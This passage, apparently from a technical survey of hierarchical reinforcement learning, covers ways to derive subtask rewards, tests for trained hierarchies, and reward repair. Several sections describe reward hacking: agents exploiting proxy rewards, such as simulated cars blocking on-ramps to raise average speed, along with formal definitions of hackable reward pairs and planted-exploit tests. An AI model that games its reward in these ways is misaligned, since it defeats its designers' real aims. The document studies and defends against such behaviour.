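1. The algorithm assumes that the expert's return is at a maximum. At a maximum the slope is zero, so a very small change to an option's policy or stopping rule should make almost no difference to the return. This gives a set of linear equations, and the algorithm finds the action values that satisfy them.
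2. It converts these values into candidate rewards. Roughly, an action's reward is its value minus the average value of the option's actions in that state, with a correction where the option might stop.
3. The slope is also zero at a minimum, so the algorithm checks the curvature and discards candidates that don't have a clear peak or valley. It reverses the sign of any valley to turn it into a peak.
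4. It combines the remaining candidates to make the peak as sharp as possible.

A sharp peak makes the reward easy to learn from, but it is not evidence that the expert cared about those differences.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method in four rooms and on a simulated car that must climb a hill. In the four rooms, the demonstrations came from an option-critic agent. A new learner reached the best policy faster with the recovered reward than with the original reward of −1 per step. When the goal moved within its room, a mix of 80% recovered and 20% original reward worked best.

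The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the researchers defined one option for gaining speed in the valley and another for driving to the top. With 20 demonstrations of each and no noise, a standard learning method found the best policy in one iteration. When they added random actions to the demonstrations, direct imitation got worse and some of the imitating cars failed to finish, but the recovered reward still led to good driving.

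The conversion in step 2 is potential-based shaping with the expert's value function as the potential, so the reward for each action already reflects its long-term consequences. This makes the single iteration less surprising. The experiments support the recovered reward as a teaching signal, but Hwang and colleagues merged the separate option rewards into one before training the new learners, so they didn't test whether options learn better when each has its own reward.

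### Rewards that should survive a change of body

A recovered reward may also depend on the expert's environment. A reward that encodes the value of each movement for a robot with short legs may mislead a robot with long ones. In *oIRL*, Venuto, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020) try to separate the goal from such details. They build on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent receives more reward when its steps look like the expert's.

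In oIRL, each option has its own discriminator and reward. The discriminator's score combines a reward that depends only on the state with a potential-based term that absorbs the effects of the particular environment. The designer chooses the number of options, and the demonstrations don't need option labels.

Venuto and colleagues trained agents on demonstrations and then tested them in changed environments without further learning. A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, got longer legs or lost part of one leg, and obstacles moved in grid mazes. oIRL beat the version without options in all eight tests when it had four options, and in seven when it had two. In one test, the long-legged ant had to push a block out of its way. Its average reward was 0.02 without options and 0.55 with four, compared with 0.90 for an agent trained on the true reward.

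These tests transferred the policy, so they are weak evidence about the rewards. A direct test would train the altered ant from the beginning on the recovered reward. Venuto and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that each option's reward converges to the true main-task reward plus a constant. If so, the rewards don't ultimately describe different subtasks, and the options' aims are no more distinct than in option-critic. When an option can vary in length, a positive constant could even do harm, because the agent receives it at every step and so gains by prolonging the option.

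Both studies used a trained or programmed agent as the expert. Human demonstrators bring further problems, such as habits unrelated to the task. If a person always walks on the left side of a corridor, the algorithm may infer that the right side is bad.

### Paying options from the high-level policy's values

An agent can also derive subtask rewards without a demonstration. Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, use the high-level policy's value estimates. Suppose an option starts in state s, runs for k steps, collects a total main-task reward of R and ends in state s′. At each step it earns

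(R + γV(s′) − V(s)) / k

where V is the high-level policy's estimate of a state's value. The amount in brackets is an estimate of the *advantage*, which measures how much better things went than the high-level policy expected.

For example, an option might start in a state worth 10, run for 10 steps without any main-task reward, and end in a state worth 14. Ignoring the discount, it earns (0 + 14 − 10)/10 = 0.4 per step. If it ends in a state worth 7, it earns −0.3 per step. In the two-room maze, an option trained this way would learn to prefer the upper door wherever the rest of the route makes that door the better choice, without anyone having to write an exit value.

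When the advantages of a whole episode are added up, the values of the states between options cancel, much as potentials do in shaping, leaving the main-task return minus the value of the starting state. Li and colleagues use this to prove that improving the options on their own reward also improves the main-task return. The proof requires that each level's training method reliably improves its own objective, that one level stays fixed while the other learns, that the discount factors are close to 1, and that options aren't very long. In practice, they updated both levels at once, and the agent learned about twice as fast and reached the same success rate.

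The formula is the same for every option, so something else has to keep the options distinct. Li and colleagues started with six skills pretrained by an existing method that uses a simple substitute reward, such as speed. They also let the options observe only the robot's own body, while the high-level policy could observe walls and goals. This kept any single option from learning to solve the maze alone, but still let it learn a skill such as turning right.

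They tested the method on an ant and a swimming robot in mazes with a reward at the goal, and on an ant that collects food and avoids bombs. The method learned faster and got better results than one that kept the same six skills fixed. In the swimmer's maze, it succeeded almost every time after fewer than 200 rounds of training, while a flat learner almost never reached the goal in either maze. The trained ant also learned mirrored and spiral mazes faster than an ant trained from scratch.

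Two methods that set positions as subgoals did no better than the flat learner. But the robots had no access to their own coordinates, which those methods need to measure distance, so the comparison provides little evidence about tasks where coordinates are available.

The main weakness is that the options depend on initially poor estimates. If the agent has never reached the goal, it has no reason to value one part of the maze above another, and the advantages provide no useful training signal for the options. Good starting skills make an early success more likely, and Li and colleagues report that the choice of these skills dramatically affects performance. If the high-level policy overestimates the value of a dead end, the options will learn to go there until experience corrects the estimate. Cao and Ray found a similar danger in exit values learned from a parent's estimates.

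### Finding out which subgoals lead to others

The methods so far start with a set of options, or at least a number of them. In a crafting game, the agent may know that wood, stone and a pickaxe exist without knowing that it needs the first two to make the third. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, have the agent discover such dependencies by experiment:

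1. The agent tries to learn an option for obtaining each item, with a reward of 1 for success. At first, it succeeds only with items that need no others, such as wood and stone.
2. It chooses an item it can obtain, say stone, and adds it to a test set.
3. It plays many episodes in which it obtains the items in the test set and otherwise acts at random, and records what else it manages to obtain.
4. It fits a simple model that predicts each item from the others, with a penalty that favours few causes. With only stone in the test set, the pickaxe probably never appears. Once the agent adds wood, it can discover that the pickaxe depends on both.
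5. It trains options for the items that have now come within reach, and repeats the process until it can achieve the final goal.

Choosing well in step 2 saves a lot of training, because many items may be irrelevant to the goal. The agent can choose the item with the largest estimated effect on the goal, or the one that seems to lie on the shortest path to it. Khorasani and colleagues prove that when the dependencies form a tree with n subgoals, the training needed grows no faster than (log n)² with targeted choices, but at least as fast as n² with random ones. The proof assumes that the agent identifies the dependencies correctly.

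In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft that rewards only the final goal, their agent learned faster than five earlier methods, including one that used causal discovery but chose among the relevant subgoals at random. On average, the agent's map of the dependencies missed 6.0 links and included 6.3 false ones, while the causal discovery algorithm from the earlier work missed 4.2 and included 15.6 false ones.

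Either kind of error wastes training. If the agent misses the link from wood to the pickaxe, it may try to learn to make a pickaxe with stone alone. If it adds a false link, it waits for an item it doesn't need. The agent also can't find some links by experiment. Suppose either coal or a lamp is enough to explore a cave, but making the lamp takes coal. The agent always gets coal before the lamp, so it can't discover that the lamp would have been enough.

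People still have to list the items, provide variables that record them, and name the final goal. The theory also assumes that the agent keeps everything it obtains, but crafting uses up materials. The rewards are the simplest possible. An option for obtaining wood earns 1 at any tree, however far that tree is from the next thing the agent needs, so it has the same fault as the coffee option that always visits the nearest station.

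### Agents that set their own subtasks

Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of options, argues that agents should form their own subtasks. He wants an agent that starts with no knowledge of its particular world and learns everything about it from experience. Such an agent would not need an expert to list items or doorways for it.

*The Oak Architecture* sets out this programme as a cycle of five steps. The agent constructs a feature, such as a detector for a situation it keeps meeting. It then sets itself a reward-respecting subtask of reaching states with that feature, learns an option for the subtask, learns a model of the option's effects, and plans with the model. The agent keeps the features and options that prove useful for planning and replaces the rest.

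Researchers have shown only parts of this cycle. Sutton and colleagues' agent in the two-room gridworld covered the steps from subtask to plan, but the researchers chose its features and subgoal. The hard part is still constructing useful features from raw experience and continuing to learn them for a long time without losing old ones.

Lintunen and Machado's Wayfarer goes further in discovering subtasks, but it ignores the main-task reward while discovering them and doesn't plan with the resulting options. It is good evidence that an agent can find useful subtasks without an expert, but not yet that it can do so in the way Sutton proposes.

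An agent that sets its own subtasks still needs someone to specify its main-task reward. If that reward doesn't account for the flower bed, the agent has no reason to construct a subtask that avoids it.

### What people supply and what can go wrong

| Approach | People still supply | Errors it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code from language, by Qian and colleagues | Options, completion rewards, main-task reward, written requirements | Faulty code, or a correct program for a badly worded requirement |
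| Option rewards from demonstrations, by Hwang and colleagues | Demonstrations divided into options | A reward that fits the demonstrations but gives wrong choices elsewhere |
| Option rewards from demonstrations, by Venuto and colleagues | Demonstrations and the number of options | The same, and options without distinct purposes |
| Advantage-based rewards, by Li and colleagues | Main-task reward, a way to train starting skills, what each level observes | Wrong value estimates |
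| Causal discovery, by Khorasani and colleagues | Possible subgoals, variables that record them, the final goal | Missing or false dependencies, and equal reward for unequal endings |
| Self-set subtasks, as Sutton proposes | Main-task reward | Useless features, wrong value estimates |

These approaches automate different parts of the expert's job, so the choice between them depends on which part the designer needs automated. Advantage-based rewards suit a designer who has a trustworthy main-task reward but can't say what each ending is worth. Causal discovery helps when the possible subgoals are obvious but their order is not. Neither can introduce a requirement that the main-task reward omits, such as keeping away from the stool with an egg, so a person has to describe or demonstrate it to the agent.

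Generating a reward from language has a practical advantage over learning one from demonstrations, because the result is a short program. A programmer who reads the Kitchen code can spot the confusion of rows and columns before training starts. A reward stored in a neural network has no line of code to correct, and its mistakes may show only when the agent acts on them.

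## Testing subtask rewards and repairing the hierarchy

A programmer can find some mistakes, such as the swapped rows and columns in the Kitchen code, by reading the reward. But many bad subtask rewards, such as equal exit values for two doors, look sensible until an agent has trained on them. A designer therefore also has to test the trained hierarchy, and some of the faults found this way don't require a new reward.

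### Five checks on a trained hierarchy

The designer can start by logging an option's subtask reward, the main-task reward it accumulated, and the return of the whole episode each time the option runs. The return matters because an option can do well while it runs but leave the next option in a worse starting state. In Dietterich's two-room maze with equal exit values, the lower door scores better on both subtask reward and accumulated main-task reward, but it leads to a lower return for the episode.

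The logs should cover all of training, because the numbers may agree early and diverge later. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which the true reward rose along with the training reward, then suddenly collapsed while the training reward kept rising. It also cites Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that agents exploited them in five.

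The next step is to tally where each option ends from each starting point. If a coffee option always ends at the nearest station, even when another station is on the way to the office, its reward is probably the same at every station. The tally should also include how long each run took and whether the option's own stopping rule or a time limit ended it.

The designer then changes the exit values and bonuses and trains again. Sutton and colleagues' hallway option avoided the penalty region at a bonus weight of 10 and crossed it at 100, so changing a bonus by a factor of ten is a reasonable start. If the behaviour stays the same, a rough guess was good enough. In the maze example, the robot changes doors when the gap between the exit values passes 2, so a designer who had guessed a gap of 2.5 would learn that a small error could change which door the robot chooses.

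The designer can sometimes find such a threshold without retraining. The linear relationship that Parr's method uses makes it possible to rescore saved policies with new exit values and see when their ranking changes. Rescoring misses any policy that only retraining would discover.

The fourth check is to start options in states their designer did not foresee, or to move the agent while an option is running. In Liu and Jing's test, a simulated ant robot was heading for a series of subgoals when, at step 10, a random event moved it to another part of the map. It made no progress until step 23, perhaps because its low-level policy couldn't act effectively so far from where the subgoal had made sense. Dietterich's taxi agent has a similar gap in its experience because *Put* usually begins where the taxi has just picked up its passenger. The agent therefore learns what a putdown leads to at the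 four marked squares and hardly anywhere else.

A designer can also plant exploits in an environment to see whether the agent uses them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to do this that lets a program detect their use with certainty, and applies it to language models. For an option in a simulated kitchen, the designer might add a square that triggers the delivery detector when the gripper is empty.

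Finally, human judges compare the behaviour with the written specification. The logs can't replace this comparison, because both rewards may omit the same requirement. Judges should rate each requirement separately, as Qian and colleagues' participants did, since an overall rating can hide which one failed. The specification should also list excessive behaviour, or judges may overlook needless detours, which the iTHOR scores didn't reflect.

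### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask reward rises while main-task return falls | The subtask reward omits a cost or overvalues an ending | Main-task reward along the route, and the tally of endings |
| Two options alternate endlessly | Each option's success puts the agent where the other one starts | Which end states count as success |
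| The high-level policy never chooses an option | The option costs more than the alternatives, or it has had too little training | Its main-task reward when the agent has to use it |
| An option never stops | Continuing earns more than any ending | Rewards per step, such as a bonus for holding an object |
| The agent stalls after a disturbance | It has to finish a subtask that no longer suits its position | Whether another option would help from there |
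| A small change in an exit value reverses the behaviour | Two endings are nearly tied | What each ending is worth in the main task |
| Both rewards are high, but people object | Both rewards omit a requirement | The written specification |

It can be hard to diagnose why an agent never chooses an option. Liu and Jing point out that subtasks the high-level policy rarely calls stay undertrained. Their poor performance then makes the policy less likely to call them. To find the cause, the designer can make the agent use the option for a while. If the option's main-task reward improves, it lacked practice. If that reward settles at a low level, the subtask reward is the more likely cause.

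### When two rewards rank policies differently

Skalse and colleagues give a precise definition of the mismatch that lets one reward rise while another falls. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. For a given environment and set of policies, the pair of rewards is *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

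Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal. Skalse and colleagues consider a proxy reward that trains the agent and a true reward that the designer cares about. In a hierarchy, the subtask reward can serve as the proxy and the main-task reward as the true reward, as long as the rest of the hierarchy stays fixed.

In the two-room maze, one policy for *Exit* reaches the upper door in five moves, a second reaches the lower door in three, and a third takes a roundabout route to the lower door in five. The goal is two moves beyond the upper door and six beyond the lower.

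| Policy | Main-task return | Subtask reward with exit values 0, 0 | With 0, −2 | With 0, −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper door | −7 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Lower door, direct | −9 | −3 | −5 | −6 |
| Lower door, roundabout | −11 | −5 | −7 | −8 |

With exit values of 0 for both doors, the pair of rewards is hackable, because switching from the upper door to the direct lower route raises the subtask reward from −5 to −3 but lowers the main-task return from −7 to −9. With 0 for the upper door and −2 for the lower, the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable on this set. But the two direct routes tie on subtask reward, so the robot may still take the worse one. With 0 for the upper door and −3 for the lower, both rewards rank the three policies in the same order.

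The last pair also becomes hackable if the set includes random behaviour. Suppose a fourth policy takes the upper door 60% of the time and the roundabout route otherwise. Its subtask reward is 0.6 × −5 + 0.4 × −8 = −6.2, slightly worse than the direct lower route's −6, but its main-task return is 0.6 × −7 + 0.4 × −11 = −8.6, slightly better than that route's −9. When each move gives a reward of −1, only a gap of exactly 4 between the doors prevents all such reversals.

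Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the set contains all policies, including stochastic ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same is true if the set is restricted to policies close to the best.

This is a much stricter standard than a designer needs, since any gap above 2 makes the robot choose the right door from this cell. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking, and that missing a complicated policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward matters less. The definition is most useful for searching the policies that training has produced for pairs that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders.

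### What later work has added

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the standard more practical by adding a baseline. Under its definition, a proxy reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than a chosen base policy. In a traffic example, the base policy is typical human driving and the proxy is average speed. Autonomous cars learn to block a highway's on-ramps, which stops the cars on the ramps but lets the rest move freely, so average speed rises.

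Suppose the base policy in the maze picks one of the two direct routes at random, for an average return of −8. The robot with equal exit values gets −9, which is below the threshold. The same robot would pass if the base policy always took the roundabout route, so a weaker base policy makes the test easier to pass.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of the earlier theory and extends it. Skalse and colleagues had also proved that, for a finite set of policies, a designer can always find a different reward that is unhackable and still informative. The correction adds the condition that the policies must not all lie on a single line when each is plotted by how often it is expected to take each action in each state.

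An agent that plans with a learned model of the world can rank two policies in the wrong order even if the reward is perfect, and having only finitely many policies doesn't guarantee a way to avoid this. For example, it may choose an option because the model wrongly predicts that the option goes around a penalty region. Designers of such agents should therefore also log where the model predicts each option will end and compare this with where it actually ends.

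### Choosing again at every step

In Dietterich's harder taxi problem, a taxi that has committed to *Navigate* can't respond at once when its passenger changes destination. Nothing is wrong with its rewards, and Dietterich's remedy leaves them alone. It generalises an idea of Leslie Kaelbling's and is called *non-hierarchical execution*:

1. In its current state, the agent considers every path down the hierarchy, from *Root* through the subtasks to a single action.
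2. For each path, it adds the action's expected reward to the completion estimates C of all the levels above.
3. It takes the action at the end of the best path. In the next state it starts again from *Root*, whether or not the last subtask has finished.

Dietterich proved that, with correct estimates, an agent that keeps choosing afresh never does worse than one that follows the hierarchical policy. Each estimate assumes that the agent will return to the old policy after the current choice, so choosing afresh again can only match or improve on the estimated result.

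But it may not do any better. In the maze with equal exit values, *Root*'s estimate of the reward after *Exit* is the same whichever move the robot makes next. Inside *Exit*, the robot therefore compares only the moves needed to leave the room, and it still takes the lower door.

The timing of the change matters too. If the taxi agent trained hierarchically and then switched all at once, it would have to rely on putdown estimates learned at only a few squares, and Dietterich warns that the results would be quite bad. Switching from the start also fails, because a parent can't learn what a subtask leads to if the subtask never finishes. Dietterich therefore limited how many actions the agent could take before control returned to *Root*. The limit began at 500 and fell by 10 with each trial until it reached 1. The agent's performance dipped as it entered unfamiliar states, but the agent recovered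 quickly and matched the best hierarchical policy sooner than an agent that always finished its subtasks.

Dietterich also tested the method on a maze of Kaelbling's, a 10-by-10 grid with 12 landmarks, where the subtasks are to reach landmarks on the way to a goal. In one example, the route through the landmarks takes 18 moves and the best route takes 10. An agent that chooses again at every step can turn off before it reaches the landmark it is heading for, which saved about one move per trip on average. A flat learner eventually saved about one more, so using landmarks still made the agent's trips slightly longer.

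### Two losses from finishing every subtask

Liu and Jing separate two losses that can occur when an agent runs every subtask to its end. *Execution suboptimality* is the loss from being unable to switch subtasks partway through. *Policy suboptimality* is the loss from training the high-level policy under that restriction, so that it never learns plans that depend on switching.

The example is a small grid with a block in the middle and a corridor on each side. Every step gives a reward of −1, and the high-level policy always chooses between two subgoals, each five steps away. A special square near the start of each corridor has a 50% chance of moving the agent forward. The left one moves it two squares, and the right one moves it to a corner five steps from the goal.

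| High-level policy | Runs subtasks to their end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to finish subtasks | −12 | −11 |
| Trained to choose again | −14 | −8 |

The usual agent takes the left corridor, which needs 12 steps. If the special square carries it forward, it lands one square past its subgoal and has to walk back, so it saves no steps. When the same policy may choose again, it picks a subgoal further on and finishes in 10 steps. Half the trips then take 12 steps and half take 10, for an average return of −11.

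The retrained agent goes right and reaches the special square in one step. If nothing happens, it steps off and on again until the square carries it to the corner. On average it fails once, which adds two steps, so the whole trip takes 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps.

The same plan backfires if the agent has to finish its subtasks. Its subgoal is halfway along the right corridor, so an agent that lands in the corner has to walk back to the subgoal before going on. The trip takes 14 steps whether or not the square carries the agent. A designer who retrains the high-level policy in this way must therefore also let the agent leave a subtask before finishing it.

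### Learning experiments with random disturbances

Retraining has the same problem that Dietterich encountered, since options aren't trained properly when they are interrupted. Liu and Jing let options finish while the agent gathers experience, but update the high-level estimates as though the agent could choose again after every step, which it does once training is over. Each update moves the estimate Q(s, o) towards r + γ max Q(s′, o′), where the maximum is over all options o′.

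They tested this with option-critic in the four rooms, adding a random event to one in three unblocked moves. In one version the agent slips to a random neighbouring cell. In the other, it can jump to any free cell, and its remaining moves can still slip. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal:

| Random event | Options | Runs options to their end | Same policy, chooses again | Retrained to choose again |
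|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Jump | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Jump | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Choosing again cut the number of steps by 14% to 20%, and retraining cut the remaining steps by 28% to 61%. The largest gain is the least certain, because the usual agents with four options varied widely in the slip version, with a standard deviation of 38.8 steps across ten policies. An agent that chose again from the start of training learned less effectively than the others.

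Option-critic trains its options on the main-task reward, so these results involve no conflict between rewards. A second set of experiments is closer to expert-specified subtasks, because the low-level policies have their own reward for reaching subgoals. Liu and Jing did not change training and only let the trained agent choose again. In the ant task with random shifts, the success rate rose from 49.1% to 72.1%. In three tasks without shifts, it rose by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points, and in two of them the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. On this evidence, choosing again is mainly useful when something unexpected can happen partway through a subtask.

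### When choosing again does harm

For a two-level hierarchy, Liu and Jing prove that choosing again before a subtask ends can't lower the return if the high-level policy is already optimal for running subtasks to their end. They warn that it may lower the return of a half-trained policy, which doesn't meet this condition.

In hierarchies with more levels, the top task must also be able to directly call everything that any subtask below it can call. It can then always continue what a lower subtask was doing, so it loses nothing by taking back control.

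Liu and Jing's counterexample has several levels and violates this condition. The problem comes from subtasks that pursue their own rewards. Suppose a robot's top task, *Deliver*, can call only *Cross*, which takes the robot to the other side of a building. *Cross* can call *North* or *South*, one for each corridor, and its reward counts only moves. The main task also subtracts 10 for using the south corridor, where people are working. The robot starts nearer the north corridor, so *Cross* calls *North*. Then somebody pushes the robot south, to a place 12 moves from the far side by the north corridor and 8 by the south.

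1. If the robot finishes its subtasks, it continues with *North* and earns −12.
2. If it chooses again from the top, *Deliver* calls *Cross*, and *Cross* now calls *South* because 8 moves are fewer than 12. The robot earns −8 − 10 = −18.

The rewards conflicted from the beginning, but this did no harm while the robot kept making a choice that happened to suit both. *Deliver* could avoid the loss if it could call *North* itself, though the formal guarantee would also require access to the single moves. Adding the penalty to the reward for *Cross* would remove the conflict.

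### Errors that need a new reward

An agent can limit the damage from a badly rewarded option by switching to a better one, if it has one and values it correctly. For example, a high-level policy could follow a shortest-path option to the edge of a penalty region and then switch to an option that goes around. This avoids the worst consequences of the first option's reward, although that reward is still wrong.

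If no option offers the better behaviour, as in the maze with equal exit values, the reward has to change. Choosing more often would not help the robot that goes back and forth between two rooms, because each of its subtasks ends after one move and it already chooses again each time. Choosing again also cannot make up for a requirement that the main-task reward omits.

Sometimes the designer can keep the reward and move part of it to another level. Dietterich considers a taxi that loses 20 points if it runs out of fuel. *Root* decides when to refuel, so *Navigate* should be able to ignore the fuel level. But if *Navigate* receives the penalty while ignoring the fuel level, it can't learn stable values, because the same move from the same square sometimes loses an extra 20 points. Dietterich has the programmer split the reward, so that the movement penalties stay at the lower level and the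 fuel penalty goes to *Root*.

The problem may also be in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that flawed rewards generally need rewriting, while environments with bugs or missing constraints generally need fixing, though the boundary between the two is fuzzy. If a simulated gripper can pass through a brick and still trigger the grasp detector, correcting the simulator is better than adding a penalty for that one trick.

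When the reward itself is wrong, people's judgements can help to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a handwritten reward and repeat four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show people pairs of attempts, one by this policy and one by a reference policy, such as an older controller, and ask which is better.
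3. Learn a correction to add to the handwritten reward, so that the sum agrees with the judgements. The training favours small corrections where the handwritten reward already ranked a pair correctly. Elsewhere, it favours lowering the reward of the worse attempt over raising that of the better one.
4. Add the correction and train again.

On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, this method matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and it needed substantially fewer judgements. A formula generated the judgements in these experiments, so we don't yet know how well the method copes with inconsistent human judges. The correction depends only on the state, the action and the next state, so a designer would have to add the current option to its inputs to use it for a rule about the stool that applies only on egg errands.
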